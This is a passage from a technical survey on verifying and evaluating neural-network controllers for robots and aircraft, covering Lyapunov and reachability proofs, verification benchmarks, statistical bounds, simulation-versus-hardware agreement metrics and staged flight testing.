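When wind of up to 0.1 m/s in either direction disturbs the cart, V no longer falls all the way to zero, so the proof shows only that a cart starting within 1.79 m of the target comes within 11 cm of it and stays there. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that V has to fall under every allowed disturbance, which makes both training and checking much harder.

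For larger plants, a suitable V is seldom obvious, so many researchers train a second network to serve as V. A program searches for states where V does not decrease, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. Once the program finds no more such states, a verifier has to confirm that none exist between the states it tried.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used verifier does this. The verifier computes guaranteed limits on a function over a whole box of states, and if the limits are too loose to decide, it splits the box and tries again. In the cart example with a = 1, for positions from 1 to 1.6 m, the pull is at most 1.6 m/s and the correction is at least 1.52 m/s, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the interval. From 1 to 1.3 m, the pull is at most 1.3 m/s and the correction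 is at least 1.52 m/s. From 1.3 to 1.6 m, the pull is at most 1.6 m/s and the correction is at least 1.72 m/s. Both halves pass, which proves the condition for the whole interval. The verifier can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

Yarbrough and colleagues divide the states differently, along the boundaries where the ReLU units in V switch on or off. V is linear within each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and only the plant's equations remain nonlinear. In one two-state example, a V with eight neurons produced sixteen regions, ten of which contained violations. The program returned these violations for further training.

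*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses networks for V that are positive by construction, so the only thing left to check is that V falls. The check excludes a small area around the target, where the fall is too close to zero to verify numerically. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the plant settles exactly at the target.

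### Reachability analysis

Some pass conditions cover a limited time, such as avoiding a collision for the next five seconds. Reachability analysis can check these directly. It starts with a box of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give in those states, and uses the plant's equations to compute a set containing every possible next state. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets overlaps the forbidden area, no run that starts in the box can enter that area during the time covered.

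An uncertain plant parameter can be treated as an extra state that starts anywhere in its range and never changes. This adds one dimension to the set of states that must be enclosed.

The enclosures grow looser with time because each step adds some slack. Suppose the cart on a flat track starts within 1 m of the target and moves by 0.1 × u at each step, with u = −2x and no delay. Its distance from the target shrinks by 20% per step. But a program that stores only the ranges of x and u loses the link between them. It adds a position of up to 1 m to a movement of up to 0.2 m, which gives a bound of 1.2 m after the first step. After ten steps, the bound is 6.2 m, although the cart is within 11 cm of the target. Better tools track how the command depends on the state, and split the starting box when the result is still too loose.

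### Quadratic constraints

A third approach, which also certifies disk margins, replaces each neuron with an inequality. In the hilltop example, let v = tanh(x). As long as the cart is within 1.5 m of the target, v lies between 0.6x and x, so:

(v − 0.6x) × (x − v) ≥ 0

With a = 1, the rate of change of V is 2x² − 4xv. Adding ten times the left side of the inequality gives:

−4x² + 12xv − 10v² = −(2x − 3v)² − v²

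This is negative unless x and v are both zero. Since the added part is never negative, the rate of change of V must also be negative. The cart therefore settles from any starting point within 1.5 m.

For a full network, software finds V and the multipliers at the same time, with one multiplier per neuron (ten in this example). Uncertain plant parameters can also have their own inequalities.

Without the 1.5 m limit, the lower line would drop from v = 0.6x to v = 0, which allows a controller that does nothing and lets the cart roll away. The proof would then fail, even though the real controller works near the target.

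### Two control laws for the F/A-18

The US Navy lost several F/A-18 Hornet fighters to an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf, in which the aircraft rolls back and forth at up to 120° per second while yawing and pitching violently. A revised control law from 2001 suppressed the motion in flight tests. In *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2009) compared the original and revised laws on a model of the aircraft in a 60° banked turn. Both laws are classical designs, but the comparison shows what linear and nonlinear analysis can each detect.

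Each region size in the table describes an ellipsoid of starting states around the turn, scaled to the usual range of each state variable. The ellipsoid's width grows with the square root of the region size.

| Measure | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin, all actuators at once | 12.5 dB | 12.7 dB |
| Phase margin, all actuators at once | 63.4° | 64.0° |
| Certified region, V from the linear model | 0.00008 | 0.00019 |
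| Certified region, improved V of degree two | 0.0035 | 0.0094 |
| Certified region, improved V of degree four | 0.0124 | 0.0253 |
| Smallest region with a diverging run | 0.0156 | 0.0295 |

The original and revised laws have almost the same linear margins, both well above the usual requirements of 6 dB and 45°. When eight aerodynamic coefficients varied together, the revised law tolerated only about 1.2 times as much variation as the original. An engineer with only these results would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the original law.

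For the simulations, Chakraborty and colleagues drew random starting states on the surface of a large ellipsoid and shrank it slightly whenever a run diverged. Up to two million runs per law gave an upper limit on the size of the safe region. Simulation can't give a lower limit, because an untested start closer in might diverge, so the lower limit comes from the Lyapunov functions. The largest safe ellipsoid has a size between 0.0124 and 0.0156 for the original law, and between 0.0253 and 0.0295 for the revised law. The ranges don't overlap, so in this model the revised law's safe region is certainly wider, by 27 to 54% in every direction.

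The linear analysis did not show this because it covers only small movements around the turn, and the falling leaf depends on effects that appear at large angles. The choice of V also mattered a great deal. The simplest one, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe as industry practice at the time, certified regions less than a tenth as wide as those the simulations suggested. Degree four was about the highest they could compute for a problem of this size.

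The exact sizes are less reliable than the ranking. The model keeps the speed constant, leaves out the actuators and their limits, and approximates the aerodynamics with polynomials fitted to angles of attack between −10° and 40°. The turn is at 26°, and the certified region for the revised law extends about 45° to either side of that, far outside the fitted range. The analysis covers a range of starting states for only one nominal aircraft, so it doesn't prove anything about aircraft with other parameters.

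### What current tools can prove for networks

In the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, developers run their verification tools on a shared set of loops with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and twelve benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the conditions. A dash means the report gives no result.

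| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, safe distance for 5 s | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor, reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
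| Spacecraft docking, speed limit | 4 | no proof | – | no proof |

The number of states does not reliably predict how hard a task is to verify. Two tools handled the twelve-state quadrotor, but nobody has solved the four-state docking task, where the speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. CORA's enclosures for it grew until they were useless, although the simulated runs looked stable. Most tools also failed on a cart with a pole, which has four states too. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is because the controller issues commands so often. It issues one every 0.02 s for 10 s, so the enclosure can loosen 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA found a proof only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

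A tool can fail to prove a condition that the controller does meet. JuliaReach couldn't prove the quadrotor's condition until the starting ranges were shrunk to a hundredth of their width, but the other two tools proved it for the full ranges. Training can also make a proof easier. On the obstacle task, CORA took 2 s for a controller trained on sets of states, compared with 412 s for one trained on single points.

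The solved cases have hardly changed since the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks. None of them varies a property such as mass or friction, so the results are little evidence of how well the tools would work on a range of plants.

Lyapunov proofs cover unlimited time, so they take longer. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and checked them with an extended version of alpha-beta-CROWN.

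| System | States | Result | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small tasks, including a pendulum | 2 | runs reach a small set around the target | 3 to 4 s each |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | runs can't leave a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no proof | – |

An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours for the two-state tasks and gave no answer for the cart with a pole. For the twelve-state quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs all converged, but a longer search often still found states where V did not fall. This V therefore can't prove that the controller is stable from all of those starts, although it may well be.

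The methods are still improving. Yarbrough and colleagues listed the regions of a ReLU network over 150 times faster than competing tools and proved stability for systems that other leading verifiers could not handle. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's two test systems, a pendulum and a vehicle following a path, are still small.

### Guarantees that are only statistical

When a proof is out of reach, conformal methods can use a set of rollouts to set a limit on the next one that is guaranteed to hold with a chosen probability. Suppose a tester runs a frozen policy 99 times and records the largest tracking error in each run. The next run's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value.

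The calculation needs no equations for the plant or the network, so it works for a policy of any size. It assumes that the recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. If the robot carries heavier loads in service than in the test, or if the developer retrains the policy after seeing the results, the guarantee no longer applies.

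The 95% is also an average over the sets of 99 runs the tester might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a limit that only 92% of later runs stay below. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for at least 95% of later runs, the tester should use the 98th smallest value instead.

If the tester draws a new plant for every run, the limit covers the next plant from the same distribution, but 5% of runs can still exceed it. Those could all be runs on plants with worn motors, where the policy might fail every time. A proof over the whole range would rule this out.

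Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, present a method for computing an upper limit on the probability of a collision, and apply it to networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. Ordinary reachability analysis treats a collision as possible however unlikely it is. Their method divides the states into cells and uses a network verifier to find every action that the controller might choose in each cell. It then assumes the worst of those actions and the worst cell that each outcome could lead to. The limit is only as reliable as the probabilities that the engineer supplies for the model, such as how likely the other aircraft is to climb.

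### Models and cameras

A proof about a controller applies to a model of the plant, and a small change to the model can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP26, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its condition if it updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, used a model in which the command changes continuously, and found an initial state from which the same network fails. Both results can be correct, but only the one whose model matches the real computer's timing is useful to a tester.

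Proofs still mostly can't cover policies that act on camera images. The networks in ARCH-COMP26 have at most 12 inputs, a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, while a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels already requires 4,096 inputs. alpha-beta-CROWN can bound the output of a convolutional network over a set of images, but a proof about the closed loop also needs a model of which image the camera records in each state, including shadows, reflections and the background. Engineers can train another network to generate those images and include it in the proof, but the result then covers only images that this network can produce.

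None of the benchmarks or test systems in these 2025 and 2026 studies uses a camera. Vision-language-action models that control robot arms often have billions of parameters, and testers still depend on rollouts, searches and statistical bounds to evaluate them.

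## Checking simulated results on hardware

Simulated rollouts, searches and proofs all rely on a model of the plant, so the tester has to check some of their results on the real machine. A robot arm can do about one run a minute, including the time to reset the scene, while a simulator can run many copies at once. The tester therefore gets far fewer hardware runs and has to plan them carefully.

### What simulators get wrong

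Contact is hard to simulate because the forces depend on friction and on the exact shape of the touching surfaces, which nobody measures for every object. Simulated motors may respond faster or more stiffly than real ones. Simulations may also leave out delays from cameras, networks and computers, and simulated images lack the lighting and calibration errors of real ones.

A policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on these errors, because training favours whatever raises the simulated return. Suppose the simulator leaves out the cart's delay. With a reward of −x² and a start 1 m from the target, the simulated return is −1/(2K), which rises with K. A policy with K = 20 gets −0.025, compared with −0.125 for policy A (K = 4). On the real cart, with its delay of 0.1 s, the K = 20 policy has k × K × T = 2, which is above the stability limit of 1.571, so the cart's swings grow.

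Policies trained on real data can't learn to exploit a simulator, but they can fail in it because the simulated images or motion differ from the real ones. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce these differences when they built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two real robot arms. To match the motion, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated hand followed the recorded path. To match the images, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

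### Predicting a success rate and ranking policies

A simulator can be used to predict a policy's real success rate or to compare policies, and being good at one doesn't make it good at the other. An acceptance test needs the real success rate, while a developer choosing between policies only needs to know which is better. Li and colleagues designed SIMPLER to compare policies.

Researchers use three main measures of agreement. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, with means R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie to a straight line:

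r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² )

The Spearman correlation ρ applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced, also counts how much each ranking mistake matters:

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = average over all i of the largest V(i, j)

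Both correlations are 1 for perfect agreement, while a perfect MMRV is 0. The table compares two invented simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 29% | 78% |
| Policy 3 | 58% | 30% | 55% |
| Policy 4 | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Pearson r | | 0.998 | 0.79 |
| Spearman ρ | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average error in the success rate | | 27 points | 11 points |

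Simulator 1 is better for choosing a policy. Its only ranking mistake is between two almost equally good policies, whereas a developer who trusted simulator 2 would pick a policy 20 points worse than the best. But simulator 1 reports half the real success rate for every policy, so it would be useless for an acceptance test. None of the three agreement measures measures this error, so a report should also give the error in the success rate.

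Pearson's r also depends on which policies the tester includes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that r can be unstable when the policies' real success rates are similar, because small random differences determine the slope of the fitted line.

### How well simulation and reality agree

On tasks with one of the two arms, Li and colleagues compared six policy checkpoints and found an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. A common shortcut, measuring how closely each policy reproduces the commands in recorded demonstrations, did far worse, with an r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. Three of the six checkpoints came from the beginning, an early stage and the end of one policy's training, and such a wide spread makes ranking easier.

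Simulated results agreed better with hardware results when the simulated arm moved more like the real one. For picking up a can, the MMRV was 0.031 with the tuned joint settings and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate ones. Matching only part of the image often didn't help. For a drawer task, adding the real background and the drawer's texture, but not the arm's, raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050.

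SIMPLER also predicted some effects of changed conditions. New patterned table surfaces lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while new plain ones lowered it by 4% and 2%, respectively. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base failed every run with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the matched versions. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X.

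Comparisons like these need a trustworthy real ranking, which takes a lot of work to produce. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies in pairs, on tasks and scenes of their choice, without knowing which policies they were running. After each of the 612 comparisons, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 real runs. The pairwise comparisons alone matched the ranking from all the runs more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. Tests on real robots can therefore also produce a misleading ranking if the tasks are too narrow.

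Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, found much weaker agreement between simulation and hardware. Their benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones on three two-armed robots, and ten policies ran on both sets. π0.5 came first in both, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on hardware, and X-VLA dropped from second to fifth. The published average scores in simulation and on hardware correlate with an r of about 0.70 and a ρ of 0.58.

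The same scores give an MMRV of 0.045, which looks better than SIMPLER's 0.056 because all the real scores lie between 0 and 23 out of 100, so no ranking mistake can count for more than 23 points. This makes MMRVs hard to compare between studies whose policies differ in quality.

Chen and colleagues repeated the real tests three times for three of the policies, including InternVLA-A1. The overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, so chance in the test runs probably doesn't explain such a large change in rank. But the simulated and real tasks deliberately differ. Each policy was also trained separately for simulation and for each robot, so the results compare training methods rather than identical networks, and are weak evidence about how a particular frozen policy would transfer.

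In the hardware runs, one policy, DM0, often sent such erratic commands that the operators had to watch it closely or step in. Simulated scores don't reveal this problem, because erratic commands in a simulator only lower the score.

### Testing inside a video model

A newer approach replaces the physics simulator with a video model, a network that predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's commands. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next command, which the model then uses to predict the next images. This avoids having to build 3D objects or estimate friction, but the network can predict events that would not happen on a real robot, such as an object vanishing from the gripper.

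The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tested eight checkpoints in a video model in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) and compared the results with more than 1,600 real runs. The video model ranked the checkpoints accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a toy or an unfamiliar object, then recreated these scenes on real tables. For the strongest checkpoint, the video model correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance least and unfamiliar objects most (r = 0.86, MMRV = 0.06), though these figures come from only a handful of conditions.

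In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) started their video model from the first images of RoboArena's real runs. Over eight policies and 4,186 simulated runs, the scores correlated closely with RoboArena's ranking (r = 0.989, ρ = 0.970). The work took 100 hours on one graphics processor. A language model that can interpret images scored each run from 0 to 5, so runs could earn credit for progress made before the video went wrong. With pass-or-fail scores, ρ fell to 0.922.

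The agreement is impressive, but it covers only eight policies, and the video model had learned from recordings of the same type of robot. Jeon and colleagues note that such models do not yet reliably keep objects consistent during long contact, so the result may not carry over to inserting plugs or turning screws.

Some validations rest on much less evidence. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. A random guess at which policy would fail has a one-in-three chance of being right.

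### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can help to estimate the real success rate, if the tester measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with paired runs, in which the policy faces the same conditions once on hardware and once in simulation. The estimate is:

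estimated real rate = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 5,000 simulated runs. In 50 further paired runs, it succeeds 62% of the time on hardware and 78% in simulation. The simulator is 16 points too optimistic on the pairs, so the estimate is:

0.80 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.64

The precision depends mainly on how often the two halves of a pair have the same outcome. If n is the number of pairs and N the number of other simulated runs, the standard error is:

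√( variance of (real − simulated) / n + variance of simulated / N )

With 5,000 simulated runs, the second term is negligible. The estimate from the 50 real runs alone has a standard error of 6.9 points. The table shows the standard error of the combined estimate, which depends on how many of the 50 pairs have two different outcomes.

| Pairs with different outcomes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 8, the fewest possible here | 5.2 points |
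| 12 | 6.6 points |
| 14 | 7.2 points |
| 22, about as many as if the outcomes were unrelated | 9.1 points |

In the best case, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 87 real runs alone. If the simulated and real results disagree in 14 or more pairs, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. More simulated runs wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the pairs.

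Badithela and colleagues tested two robot policies and needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware runs to reach a given precision. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To guard against this, they offer a version that combines the corrected interval with one from the real runs alone, splitting the permitted 5% chance of error between the two.

The correction removes the simulator's own bias on average. If the corrected estimate is still biased, the usual cause is a poor choice of pairs of simulated and hardware trials. Suppose the simulator is 5 percentage points too optimistic with light objects and 27 points too optimistic with heavy ones, and the two are equally common. Pairs drawn from both give the right correction of 16 points, which lowers a simulated estimate of 0.80 to 0.64. If the tester runs only light objects on hardware, the correction is 5 points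 and the estimate is 0.75.

The tester should draw all the conditions from the distribution expected in service, then choose at random which of them to run on hardware. Dropping awkward real runs, or replacing them with easier ones, biases the estimate. So does tuning the simulator on the same pairs of real and simulated runs later used to measure its error. Copying the real scene inexactly in simulation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the tester builds the simulated scenes the same way for the pairs as for the runs done only in simulation.

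### Spending a small hardware budget

Random runs are right for estimating an average, but a tester may also want to know where the policy works and where it doesn't. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, choose each new run according to what the earlier ones have left uncertain:

1. Run the policy under 30 randomly chosen conditions and score its progress on the task.
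2. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the score and its uncertainty for every condition.
3. Run the policy under the condition that should teach the surrogate the most.
4. Add the result and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

They compared several surrogates and rules for step 3. The best combination used a group of small neural networks, each trained on the same results from different starting weights. The program picked conditions where each network made a confident prediction but the predictions disagreed. Testing a condition with a random outcome teaches less, because another run wouldn't make the outcome easier to predict.

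The policy was a version of π0, controlling an arm that had to pick up a block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a block inside. The conditions combined up to 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. Liao and colleagues first ran all 2,331 conditions the arm could reach, so that they knew the policy's actual scores. When limited to 100 runs, most of the active methods matched or beat random choice. They typically needed 20 to 40 fewer runs to match the best accuracy that random testing reached in predicting the scores.

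The object's position affected the score most, followed by the camera's position and then the table's height. This order partly reflects the size of the changes, since the table moved by only 2.5 cm, while the objects moved by about 15 cm and the camera by 75 cm.

Liao and colleagues selected runs from recorded results instead of choosing them live, and assumed that repeated runs under one condition would give nearly the same score. They also measured the savings in runs, not hours. If moving the camera takes five minutes, finishing all the runs at one camera position before moving it may be quicker.

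Actively chosen runs aren't a random sample, so their plain average doesn't estimate the success rate, and they can't serve as the pairs in the correction above. The 30 random runs at the start can serve both purposes if the tester draws them from the conditions expected in service.

### Testing a flight controller in stages

When a failure could destroy the machine or hurt someone, the tester has to limit the possible damage before knowing how the policy behaves. Atreya and colleagues do this on a small scale by having a trained evaluator, ready to intervene, run each new policy in a few scenes before anyone else receives it.

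An aircraft needs more protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the safety of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers one aircraft into formation with another. The test aircraft would be either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet, both of which can imitate other aircraft and let an experimental controller fly. The paper contains no flight results, but it shows how the layers of protection work together.

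| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | sends the commands for joining the formation |
| Run-time filter | changes commands that would lead to a collision or out of the permitted area |
| Safety trips | disconnect the experimental system and restore the aircraft's normal handling |
| Safety pilot | can take over at any time |

The filter alters each command as little as possible. Let h be the distance to a wall behind the cart's target. The filter sends the command closest to the policy's that still satisfies:

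rate of change of h ≥ −2 × h

When the cart is 10 cm from the wall, the filter limits its approach speed to 0.2 m/s. If the policy commands 1 m/s towards the wall, the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s, but it leaves a command to retreat unchanged. The filter also needs its own tests because it is a feedback loop with a delay. If the speed limit in m/s were 11 times the distance in metres instead of 2 times, a delay of 0.1 s could make the cart overshoot into the wall.

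Before any flight, the tester can use hardware-in-the-loop simulation to measure the flight computer's true delay, then repeat the margin tests with that delay. Under the plan, the real test aircraft can next fly with a virtual lead aircraft, either computer-generated or flown by a person in a ground simulator, so the two cannot collide. A real lead aircraft joins only after that, flying a planned manoeuvre. All flights take place in daylight and good weather, between set altitudes and within a restricted part of the test aircraft's normal range.

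That plan covers only a first demonstration. To test a wider range of conditions afterwards, the tester should relax one limit at a time and compare the measured response with the simulated one before going further. If the aircraft overshoots more than predicted at low speed, the simulator is a poor guide to higher speeds, even if every flight so far has been safe. The tester also has to count each intervention by the filter, the trips or the pilot, because a flight that ended safely only after the pilot took over is a failure of the learned controller.

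### What to repeat after a change

Test results belong to one set of network weights on one machine. The table lists the minimum to repeat after common changes.

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | every test and proof that involved the policy, including the paired runs | tasks, pass conditions, parameter ranges, measurements of the plant |
| New motor, gripper or load | measurements of the plant, margins, parameter variations, proofs, hardware runs | camera calibration, if the camera hasn't moved |
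| New or moved camera | calibration, image variations, hardware runs | measurements of the motors |
| New computer or control software | delay, control rate, margins, hardware-in-the-loop runs, a sample of the other tests | measurements of the mechanical parts |
| Another robot of the same model | a check of each sensor and motor, a few hardware runs | simulated results, if the new robot's parameters lie within the tested ranges |
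| Updated simulator | simulated runs, including the simulated half of each pair | real runs |

Retraining the policy invalidates more of the earlier hardware results than any other change, even if the new policy has a higher return. The old correction for simulator error no longer applies either, because the error depends on the policy. In SIMPLER, for example, changing the arm's colours in the same simulator affected Octo-Base much more than RT-1-X.

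Small hardware changes can affect performance as much as new weights. For example, turning the main camera by 10° sharply lowered success in LIBERO-RIG. New software can do similar harm by changing the timing. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) point out in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* that learning on physical robots can be highly sensitive to delays and to the time between commands.

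Two robots of the same model can differ too. Mahmood and colleagues used two small wheeled robots, one of which had two wall sensors that always read zero. They kept their comparison fair by running each algorithm equally often on both robots. An engineer installing a policy on the faulty robot would have needed to find those sensors first.
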